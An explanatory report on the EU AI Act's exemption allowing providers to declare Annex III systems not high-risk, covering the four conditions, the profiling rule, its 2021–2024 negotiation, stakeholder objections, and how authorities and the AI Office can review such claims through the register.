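# Article 80 of the EU AI Act: how authorities can challenge a provider's claim that its AI system is not high-risk

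## How a provider can declare that a listed system is not high-risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU's legislature amended it two years later with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans a few practices and leaves most AI systems largely unregulated. High-risk systems fall in between, and a company may sell one only if it meets a long set of requirements. Most of the responsibility for meeting them falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name.

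*EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, lists the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm expects meeting them to take months of design and testing, so a provider has good reason to look for a lawful way to avoid the high-risk classification.

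Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts or medical devices, and for those the way out described here does not exist. It exists only for systems whose use appears in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
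- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each of its eight areas, the annex lists particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or scoring a person's credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the list of uses is exhaustive, so a tool is not covered merely because it operates in one of the areas. Article 6(2) makes every listed system high-risk. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

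Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category. The Commission calls this exemption the "filter", and providers apply it to their own systems without prior approval. Article 80 lets an authority review a provider's decision and, if the authority disagrees, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

A system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, so it has a good deal of control over the classification. But the European Commission warns in the general part of its draft guidelines that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. A product advertised as suitable for nearly everything also counts as intended for the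 listed uses, unless the provider rules them out clearly and consistently across all its materials.

### The general test and the four conditions

According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, a listed system is not high-risk where it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) says this last phrase means that the system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. This general test is followed by four conditions, of which the system has to meet at least one. The 2026 amendment did not change these rules. It added only three paragraphs to Article 6, all about product safety, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital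 Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The **narrow procedural task** condition covers clerical work on data, such as sorting documents, changing their format or finding duplicates. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scans visa files, converts the pages to searchable text, puts items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. That system can qualify, but not if it also ranks the documents by their value, hides some of them, labels material "useful" or "less useful", or suggests how credible the applicant is. Those functions involve value judgements, which do part of the official's assessment for them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's commentary, cites a further qualifying example from the draft, a hiring tool that writes job descriptions from inputs a recruiter has defined.

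One ground for declaring that a listed system is not high-risk is that it improves the result of a completed human activity. A person must have finished the work and reached a result before the system acts on it. A system that flags errors or contradictions in finished work can qualify, but one that checks a human decision or plan and returns a substantially different solution cannot. The European Commission points out that the legislature chose the word "improve" over "review", and concludes that the system's changes must not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. This distinction seems less clear in practice than in the examples, because there is little reason to flag a contradiction in a benefits decision unless someone might then change the decision. The Commission's draft does not really explain how a provider should treat that case.

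**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system can qualify if it looks for patterns in earlier human decisions, or for departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment "without proper human review". The recital's example is software that spots anomalies in a teacher's grading. The draft guidelines add a quality-assurance system that analyses eligibility checks officials have already completed, without proposing outcomes on live cases or evaluating the staff. A system does not qualify if it infers criteria from old decisions and uses them to propose a new assessment. The European Commission acknowledges that this condition permits a more substantive role than the other three, because the comparison may lead a person to reconsider and even replace the original assessment. It therefore expects a meaningful review, in which the reviewer re-examines what the first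 assessor considered as well as the system's output.

The last condition covers preparatory tasks, which are done before an assessment begins, such as indexing, searching or linking files. For example, when an official is deciding on a claim for public benefits, a system that supplies the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps the agency's internal guidelines can qualify, because it offers general references and does not analyse the claim. A system that produces a recommendation or an evaluation for that particular claim does not qualify. The European Commission considers its role decisive, even though an official still signs the decision. In any field, whether a task is preparatory depends on its place in the decision process and how close it comes to the final human decision.

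### Why profiling always rules out the exemption

Under the final rule in Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for the exemption. The provider cannot argue that the profiling is harmless or minor, because the rule applies "notwithstanding" the general test.

The Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to the European Commission, the definition has three elements: automated processing, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of an individual. An AI system's processing is always automated, so a provider needs to check only the data and the aim. Typical aims include analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily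 profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. A customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from container numbers, routing and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

The draft's main example is a system that monitors recruiters. An employer uses it to find hiring decisions that deviate from past patterns, which could fit the pattern-detection condition. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. Profiling any natural person rules out the exemption, not only profiling the job applicants, whom the listing of recruitment systems most obviously protects.

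Combined with the definition of profiling, this rule probably removes more systems from the exemption than any dispute over the four conditions. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, and a credit scoring system, for example, can hardly work without profiling. The exemption therefore mostly covers software that handles documents, text or past decisions around such an evaluation.

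### How strictly the Commission reads the exemption

According to the European Commission, a system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, and no other grounds count. The Commission also wants each condition interpreted narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. A component that would qualify on its own loses the exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a listed decision.

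The Commission says a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into an exempt one "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would be odd if promising it removed that status. Human involvement also doesn't affect whether a system is listed, because that depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human in the loop does not change. It can count as evidence for an exemption, for instance by showing that a task is preparatory because a person does the assessment afterwards.

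The draft's most contestable claim is that the provider faces "no separate or independent assessment" of risk. On this reading, a system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if certain risks remain, and the general test at the start of Article 6(3) adds no further requirement.

The Act's wording only partly supports this. The general test is followed by the sentence "The first subparagraph shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". The Commission takes this to mean that fulfilling one condition is enough. A stricter reader can reply that the sentence only determines when the general test applies, and that the system must still pass it. The legislature could have written that a system meeting a condition is deemed to pose no significant risk, but it did not; the word "deemed" comes from the draft guidelines.

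Other parts of Article 6 support the Commission's reading, though. Paragraph 6 lets it add new conditions by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission would have little use for that power if providers could already argue low risk directly, so the claim that the conditions are exhaustive looks sound. Paragraph 7 requires the Commission to delete a condition when the level of protection requires it, which suggests that meeting a condition is enough to exempt a system. The pattern-detection condition also suggests this, because it allows a system to influence a completed assessment if there is proper human review first, and a separate ban on material influence would forbid much of what the condition allows.

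In its draft, the European Commission rules out a separate assessment but adds in the same paragraph that the conditions must be read in the light of the general test, so that the system "should not materially influence the outcome of the decision". Skipping the separate assessment therefore makes little difference, because the provider still has to consider material influence when deciding whether its task is really narrow or preparatory. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) advises companies that a system should not materially influence decisions, whichever condition it meets.

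The two readings still differ in borderline cases. One of the draft's examples of a procedural task is a system that detects incomplete forms and starts their return to the applicant. Such a system might sometimes send back complete visa forms, causing applicants to miss a deadline. If meeting a condition is enough, the provider can still claim the exemption, provided the task counts as narrow and procedural. If the general test stands on its own, the provider would also have to consider how often this happens and how much it harms applicants. On the Commission's reading, an authority that doubts a self-declaration has to show that the system falls outside the claimed condition or that it profiles people, so evidence of harm would help only indirectly.

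On balance, the Commission's reading seems better, mainly because of paragraph 6 and the pattern-detection condition, but the case for it is not strong enough that a provider should make a product depend on it.

### Objections from both sides

The Commission opened a consultation on the draft the day it was published. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, is among those who want a tighter exemption. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group argues that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the conditions. CDT Europe is asking the Commission to openly adopt this stricter reading of Article 6(3).

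The group also complains that some of the examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. CADE reports that the group wants more weight on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's output while formally keeping responsibility for the decision. The objection does not undermine the draft's general rule, under which human involvement alone is already not enough. It is stronger against the pattern-detection condition, which depends on proper human review. A provider can describe a careful review in its instructions, but the customer's staff will carry it out, perhaps with two minutes per case.

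The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, has the opposite worry. It argues in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that sorting data into "useful" and "less useful" by criteria a human has set should count as a narrow procedural task. Its example is a system that classifies whether job applicants have the required experience, where a recruiter sets the requirement beforehand and reviews the result. The example is weak because deciding from someone's personal data whether they are experienced enough for a job looks a lot like evaluating a personal aspect of them. The profiling rule would therefore probably apply to the system even if the Commission rewrote the paragraph on procedural tasks.

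BSA has a stronger case when it asks for an objective threshold for "material influence", because the draft uses the phrase repeatedly but never says how much influence is material. BSA would place summaries, reference documents and any output that needs substantive human interpretation below the threshold. The last category would be very broad, and it resembles the human-review argument that CDT Europe wants the Commission to exclude. BSA also objects to the rule on components of larger systems, which BSA says treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole system. Finally, it asks for a transition period in which authorities would not treat good-faith mistakes about the exemption as circumvention.

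The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small developers, makes a related argument in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asks the Commission to describe an entry in Annex III as a "rebuttable presumption" that a system is high-risk. In one sense it already is, since a provider can rebut it by meeting a condition. But Article 6(3) is worded as a derogation, which invites a narrow reading, and the new label would encourage argument about the individual case. ACT also wants human involvement to count in favour of an exemption where it is "genuine and capable of altering the outcome", and asks for a light documentation template for small firms.

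The European Commission notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May, and the consultation, after an extension, ran until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December 2026 the May text still appeared to be the current one, so any of the examples above could change.

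### What the provider owes in return

A provider that claims the exemption does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and neither do the organisations that use its product. Article 6(4) still requires the provider to document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, which also holds high-risk systems, and give the documentation to national authorities on request.

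The Act does not spell out what the assessment has to contain. The European Commission proposes four items:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls under Annex III
- which condition or conditions it meets, and why
- why it does not perform profiling

The list does not include an estimate of possible harm, which is consistent with the Commission's view that the conditions replace a separate risk assessment. A provider can therefore complete the file without testing the system on anyone or recording how often it makes mistakes.

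To use the exemption, a provider must accept that its system is listed in Annex III. Article 6(4) does not apply to a provider that concludes its system falls outside Annex III, so that provider has nothing to document or register under it. The European Commission asks providers that use the exemption to keep their assessment ready at any time for a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It also encourages organisations buying an exempt system to look up the provider's claim in the database before relying on it.

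## How the exemption and its check were negotiated, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained neither the exemption nor its review procedure. The EU's two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added both. Each legislator first adopts its own version of a proposal, and then their negotiators meet the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on a common text. The AI Act took five trilogues, from June to December 2023. Spain chaired the Council in the second half of that year, and its officials wrote regular notes for the other governments. The most useful is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 25 September, which has the competing versions side by side.

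### Three starting positions

Under the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, every system listed in Annex III was high-risk. A provider could dispute whether its product was on the list, but could not escape that classification by arguing that a listed product was harmless.

The Council kept this default but added an exception. In the version governments unanimously adopted on 6 December 2022, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action concerned, and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The Commission would have had a year after the law entered into force to specify, in binding implementing rules, when an output counted as accessory. A provider would not have had to notify an authority that it considered its system exempt, or register the system.

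Parliament went further. Its members (MEPs) were discussing a test based on the risk of harm as early as January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*. In the version they adopted on 14 June, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Whether a risk was significant depended on the combined severity, intensity, likelihood and duration of the harm, and on how many people it could affect. A severe but unlikely harm to one person might therefore count, as might a mild harm that a whole group was likely to suffer for years.

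Such a test leaves the provider a lot of discretion, and Parliament paired it with a duty to give notice. A provider that considered its listed system safe enough had to send a reasoned notification to a national authority, or to the proposed EU AI Office if the system was intended for two or more countries. The notification could be as short as one page. The authority had three months to object and had to explain any objection. The provider could then respond with further arguments.

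The provider could start selling as soon as it had sent the notification, so this was not prior approval. But a provider that misclassified its system and put it on the market before the three-month deadline for objections could be fined, while one that waited apparently could not. Every year the authorities would also have told the AI Office how many notifications they had received, in which areas, and what they had decided.

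### Why the legislators wanted an exemption

Annex III lists uses of AI, and a single use, such as deciding on welfare claims, can involve many pieces of software, some of which do little more than manage files. Requiring the full set of high-risk measures for a translation tool because a welfare office uses it would be expensive and protect hardly anyone. In a recital to its 2022 version, the Council argued that a system should be high-risk only when its output matters enough to the decision to endanger the interests that the law protects. It gave translation for information and document management as examples of software that may fall below that level.

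The compromise draft of September 2023 gives more detailed reasons, one for each of the three conditions it then contained. A narrow procedural task, such as labelling files, is so generic that performing it in a sensitive setting does not increase its risks. Software that confirms or improves a minor part of a human assessment only adds a layer to that assessment. A preparatory task comes before other steps, which typically reduce the risk. The last reason is the least convincing, because if a search tool fails to find a document that supports someone's claim, the official who later decides the claim has no particular reason to notice.

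The Council had also tried to limit the burden by company size. Its 2022 version exempted micro and small enterprises from the high-risk rules for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. In September 2023 the Presidency proposed dropping this exemption, partly because a harmful system's effect on people's rights does not depend on its provider's size. That left what the software does as the main ground for exempting a provider, which seems the better principle.

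Industry made a broader version of the proportionality argument. After the legislators reached their deal, CCIA, an association of technology companies, promoted a study by the law professor Martin Ebers. The study found that the Act was not truly risk-based and would raise compliance costs without justification. It also found too little empirical evidence for how the Act classifies high-risk systems. A test like Parliament's also has some academic support. Cabral argues in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that a fixed list serves neither fundamental rights nor legal certainty, and that a test would have held up better over time.

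The legislators also spared some minor tools by narrowing entries in the list. The Commission had listed systems for "advertising vacancies", which the negotiators narrowed to systems for placing targeted job advertisements. They also limited the entry on allocating tasks to workers, so that it covered only allocation based on behaviour or personal traits. An advantage of narrower entries is that the legislature, not the provider, decides which systems are high-risk. But nobody can foresee every harmless tool that a court or a school might use, so narrower entries alone would probably have left some of them in the high-risk category.

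### The civil society campaign

Many civil society organisations wanted no exemption at all. On 7 September 2023 a coalition published a joint statement calling the changes to Article 6 a "dangerous loophole". The statement had more than 115 signatories according to *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), from the European digital rights network EDRi, and 118 according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). The coalition asked the legislators to restore the Commission's original wording, which meant rejecting both the Council's version and Parliament's version, with its duty to notify an authority.

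The central objection in the statement, published in full in Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, was that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. EDRi added that companies have a profit incentive to understate the risk. The statement predicted that it would be unclear which systems were high-risk, and that the answer would differ between countries. It also predicted that national authorities would lack the resources to monitor the self-assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones by skipping the safety requirements. That advantage should have concerned industry too, since a careful provider could spend months on compliance while a competitor claimed an exemption for much the same product.

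A second letter followed on 27 September. *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter from Amnesty International and dozens of other organisations, pointed out that when a provider declares its system exempt, it also removes the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. A police force or welfare agency could thus escape its obligations towards the people affected because of its supplier's decision. The signatories also wanted deployers to assess the effect of every high-risk system on fundamental rights, but that duty would not cover exempt systems either.

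The argument about incentives is hard to dispute. The argument about legal uncertainty was strong against the two versions then under negotiation, because "purely accessory" and "significant risk" are both vague, but it is weaker against a short list of defined tasks. Neither the statement nor the letter addresses the legislators' main concern, which was tools that merely sort files for a listed use. The September statement also attributes the exemption to lobbying by "Big Tech" but cites no evidence of it.

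### The Legal Service paper and the October agreement

By the time of the second letter, the negotiators already had a different design. In the draft of 25 September, the Presidency returned to the Council's default, under which a listed system is high-risk unless an exception applies, and replaced the "purely accessory" test with the three conditions. Providers would assess their own systems, document the result and register it. A new Article 65a replaced Parliament's notification duty. It let a market surveillance authority later evaluate a system that its provider had declared not high-risk, and order the provider to comply. According to the Presidency, the remaining disagreement was that Parliament wanted looser conditions, to give providers more freedom. This was surprising, because Parliament was pressing for more prohibitions elsewhere in the Act.

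The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, did not settle the matter. On 13 October, Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* reports that the lawyers criticised the exemptions but the lead MEPs kept them. The article does not give the lawyers' reasoning.

The paper is public, however. Schmalenberger requested it from Parliament under the EU's rules on access to documents, as described in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023). Parliament replied that its Legal Service had "not established a formal legal opinion on the matter". It had found only an informal "non-paper", which it then published in its document register as EP-PE_AVS(2023)3467. The paper's informal status affects its authority more than the strength of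 its arguments, and even a formal opinion would not have bound MEPs.

The Council Presidency also planned to keep to its existing mandate on classification at the next trilogue, according to the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023, which has the same title as the September one. On 24 October the two sides agreed on the mechanism.

Digital Watch's summary of the lead MEPs' revised text mentions the profiling rule, review by market surveillance authorities, fines for misclassification and the Commission's power to adjust the conditions. All four were already in the Presidency's draft of 25 September, more than two weeks before the paper, which suggests they were not concessions to the lawyers. The Council had already written in its 2022 recital that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory, and the September draft turned this into a rule without exceptions.

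The Council of the European Union's note of 24 November 2023, again under the same title, contains several changes from the September text. Some made the exemption easier for providers to use, as Parliament had wanted. The negotiators added the condition on detecting decision patterns, and a procedural task no longer had to be "of low complexity". Others made the exemption stricter. Under the September text, the Commission could simply have updated the conditions. The November text added the limits on this power that Article 6 still contains, such as the need for concrete and reliable evidence, and barred the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a law firm's commentary published two days after the fourth trilogue, still described this power as an open issue, so the limits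 may date from the weeks that followed.

The negotiators also added the general test, which refers to "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. The phrase seems to come from Parliament's amendments to Annex III, where it extended the list to systems that materially influenced decisions on university admission or on dismissal, as well as those that made them. The September draft no longer had the phrase in those two entries. A month later it appeared in the exemption, where it restricts what an exempt system may do.

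These drafts are relevant to the dispute over whether a system that meets one of the conditions must also pass the general test. Under the September draft, a listed system did not pose a significant risk "if one or more of the following conditions are fulfilled". In the October agreement, the general test was followed by the words "This shall be the case if" and then the conditions. Both versions are more consistent with the Commission's view that one condition is enough than with the stricter reading, which makes the Commission's view more plausible. However, the sentence in the published Act is worded differently, and a court would give that wording more weight than the negotiating drafts.

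The final trilogue of 6 to 8 December dealt with other matters. In the Council of the European Union's note of 26 January 2024, the Presidency listed the classification mechanism among the points on which the negotiators had already compromised. On 13 March 2024, the European Parliament (2024) adopted a position that replaced its amendments of June 2023 and dropped their notification procedure. Article 65a became Article 80 when the legislators renumbered the Act. Algolia's *Article 65a*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, has an outdated heading about systems that a provider classifies as not high-risk "in Application of Annex III". The conditions were in that annex in September, but the negotiators later moved them to Article 6.

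### From prior notice to later review

| Version | Who decides whether a listed system is high-risk | When an authority looks at the claim | What a wrong claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | The legislature, through the list | Never, since no claim is possible | Not applicable |
| Council, December 2022 | The provider, under the "purely accessory" test | No special procedure | No special fine |
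| Parliament, June 2023 | The provider, under the "significant risk" test | Within three months of the notification | A fine, if the provider sold the system before the deadline for objections |
| Final text, 2024 | The provider, under four conditions, but never for profiling | Later, if the authority has sufficient reason to doubt the claim | An order to comply, and a fine if the provider disobeys it or misclassified the system to circumvent the rules |

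The final text partly answers the objection about legal uncertainty. Its four described tasks are easier to apply than an open question about significant risk, and the profiling rule settles many of the most sensitive cases. But the Council's version would have obliged the Commission to define the exemption in binding rules, whereas the final text requires only guidelines with examples. The guidelines came late and are still a draft. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission wrote them for market surveillance authorities as well as for companies, which could help authorities in different countries reach the same answers. But CDT Europe, which signed the rule-of-law letter in 2023, warns that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application of the law, according to CADE.

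The coalition's fear of uneven enforcement remains justified. Article 65a requires an authority that reviews a system also used outside its own country to inform the Commission and the other member states of the result, but it does not give poorly funded authorities more staff. Morgan Lewis also asked in October 2023 what burden of proof would apply to a claimed exemption. Article 65a sets a threshold for opening an evaluation but does not specify that burden.

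The legislators left the objection about public authorities largely unanswered. They did require some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The Presidency described this requirement in January 2024 as a "light version" of Parliament's idea, and it does not apply to a system that the provider has validly declared exempt. Much of the software that would worry the signatories evaluates individuals, so the profiling rule helps. If a system influences decisions without profiling anyone, the rule does not help, and a provider's wrong claim of exemption stands unless an authority notices it.

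The loss of prior notice most affects authorities' ability to spot misclassified systems. Under Parliament's design, every claim would have gone to an authority, which would have had a deadline to respond. Under Article 65a, an authority must evaluate a system only if it has "sufficient reasons" to suspect a misclassification, and the provider has no duty to send it anything unless asked. The register is the main substitute for prior notice, and the legislators argued over it again in 2025 and 2026. The yearly reports on notifications and decisions, which would have given the public a simple way to learn how often providers claim the exemption and how often authorities disagree, were also dropped.

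Later review has advantages, though. Parliament wanted notifications as early as possible, ideally during development, when an authority could have judged little more than a one-page description. An authority that reviews a product on the market can look at how it works and how customers use it. It also has no three-month deadline. Under Parliament's version, an authority that missed the deadline could still act against a system that presented a risk, but it seems to have lost the chance to object to the classification alone. The coalition's point about resources therefore counts against prior notice, because an understaffed authority would have missed many deadlines, and each time the provider would have been safe from the fine for misclassification.

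Later review seems to be a better way to examine doubtful claims, but it makes them harder to find. The legislators could have avoided this drawback by keeping a short notification to the authority and dropping the deadline. This would have added very little work for providers, since they have to write a summary for the register anyway.

The change in the fine is harder to defend. Parliament's version penalised misclassification without requiring authorities to prove a motive, at least for providers that did not wait for the deadline. Article 65a penalises misclassification only where the provider meant to circumvent the requirements. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption out of carelessness, and complies once an authority orders it to, pays no fine under that article, however long the product has been on sale.

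## Who can check a self-declaration, from when and with what information

A member state's market surveillance authority normally reviews self-declarations. It can request documents, evaluate systems and, if necessary, impose fines, according to the European Parliament's in-house research staff (Members' Research Service, 2026). A separate authority may do this for financial institutions or law enforcement, so one country can have several reviewing authorities.

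### Which claims go to the AI Office

The European Union's 2026 amendment rewrote Article 75 and made the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots), if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
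- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms

If OpenAI sold a tool for sorting job applications, built on its own model, and declared it exempt, the AI Office would review that claim. If a start-up made the same claim about a similar tool built on OpenAI's model, a national authority would review it instead. National authorities will probably still review most of the small, specialised software that the exemption was meant for, because few of its makers train general-purpose models.

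Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for four kinds of system: those related to products under EU product safety law, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and those that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves. The last exception applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". That paragraph is about financial institutions, so it is unclear what the condition means for the police. According to a recital, responsibility should stay national mainly where a sector already has its own supervisor. The exceptions don't cover hiring, education or public benefits, and they don't apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

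The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but supervises the organisations that use them only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. A city council that uses such a system is still supervised by its national authority. That authority might learn from the council that a supposedly preparatory tool in fact recommends decisions, but have no power to review the provider's declaration.

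A national authority can, however, ask the AI Office to act. Under the new Article 75(2a), the authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement. Its request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and give the reasons for the suspicion. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact, the body that each member state names for communication about the Act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. This deadline covers only the decision on whether to look into the case. Article 75a also lets an authority send a request when it merely has "reason to suspect" non-compliance, but sets no deadline for the reply, so an authority with good evidence is better off using Article 75(2a).

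The AI Office can find out more than someone reading the register. It can ask a company for information by "simple request", which the company may decline, or require the information by formal decision. It can also inspect business premises, question staff, and order a provider to give access to its system and explain it. It may use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

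Staffing may be the tighter limit. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time-equivalent staff for the new supervision and an EU-level testing programme, and planned to reassign 15 of them from existing staff. They would supervise every system in the AI Office's remit, not just the exempt ones. The final text requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

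### How many national authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, and another 12 had legislation pending. This count somewhat understates readiness for Article 80, because a country with only a market surveillance authority could still review a self-declaration. Notifying authorities deal with the bodies that certify high-risk systems and have no role in that review.

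The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendment was published on 24 July, reports that several countries had still not appointed market surveillance authorities, though others, including Italy and Ireland, had. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, found that Denmark had not named its national supervisor and therefore had no route for complaints.

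By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission of their single points of contact, according to the Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Without a single point of contact, an authority has no proper channel for sending a reasoned request to the AI Office. These numbers have probably risen since. But designation is a legal step, and the counts do not show whether an authority has staff who can judge if software really performs a narrow procedural task.

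### The dispute over the register

Authorities must know about a claim before they can challenge it, so they rely heavily on the duty in Article 49(2) to register exempt systems in the EU database. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says this duty is meant to ensure that exempt systems are traceable.

Six months before it published those guidelines, the Commission had proposed to abolish the registration duty. Its proposal of 19 November 2025 would still have required providers to document their assessment. The Commission argued that these systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks, so providers should not have to bear the burden of registering them. It estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for the whole package of amendments, which also included lighter documentation for mid-sized companies and looser rules on monitoring products after sale. The estimate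 therefore does not show what registration costs. It also does not include the number of systems that providers are likely to declare exempt, although the size of the burden depends on that number.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the amendments did not change which systems are regulated or the substantive requirements. That is correct for the legal tests, but the conclusion also depends on providers applying those tests correctly, and the register exists for cases where they do not.

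In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against deleting the registration requirement for exempt systems, which they thought would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. Digital rights groups also opposed the deletion. The case for registration was stronger than in 2023, when Parliament had proposed that an authority be notified of every claim instead. That proposal had since been dropped, so without registration, authorities would have had to discover exempt systems through advertising, complaints or chance.

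The Council restored the duty to register in its negotiating position of March 2026, and the text that Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June keeps it. A recital in the 2026 amendment calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To make registration more proportionate, the legislators removed two items from the entry: the short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers its system not high-risk (Annex VIII, Section B, point 7) and the list of member states where the system is available (point 9).

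These deletions are unlikely to save providers much work. A provider must still write down its reasons in the assessment, so it could have copied a summary from there, and it presumably knows where it sells its product. The Commission mostly failed to get what it wanted, but authorities and the public lost two of the more useful parts of the entry.

### What an entry in the register shows

Section B still requires the provider to enter, and keep up to date:

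- its name, address and contact details, and those of anyone who submits the entry for it
- the name and contact details of its authorised representative, if it has one
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it
- a description of the intended purpose
- the condition or conditions of Article 6(3) on which it relies
- whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled

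The most useful check is to compare the intended purpose in the database entry with the condition the provider claims. If a provider describes a tool that ranks applicants for social housing and claims that it performs a preparatory task, the description practically contradicts the claim. An authority can also compare the entry with the company's website, since sales material counts towards the intended purpose. A tool that "organises applications" in the database but "finds your best candidates" in an advertisement deserves a closer look. An authority could also look for patterns, such as one company claiming the exemption for all its hiring software.

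A plausible entry proves little. The provider wrote it knowing that authorities would read it, and need not explain why the condition applies or why the system does not profile anyone. The entry also contains nothing about accuracy or errors. An authority can't conclude much from a missing entry either, because the provider may have decided that its product falls outside Annex III or may have ignored the duty to register.

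Because database entries do not list the countries where a system is sold, an official in Lisbon can read every public entry but cannot tell which systems are sold in Portugal. All 27 countries might examine the same well-known product while nobody examines an obscure one. Authorities could divide the entries among themselves, for instance by the provider's address, but the Act does not require them to.

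The loss of the summary matters less to authorities than to journalists, competitors and campaigners, because only authorities can ask for the full assessment. The other groups can still see which condition each provider claims, but no longer the reasoning. They cannot see any entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, because Article 49(4) puts these in a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities.

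The register will at least make it possible to count claims. Without an official estimate of how many systems will use the exemption, the number of entries would be the first real evidence of how widely it is used, though the count would be too low if some providers fail to register.

### Documents, complaints and other authorities

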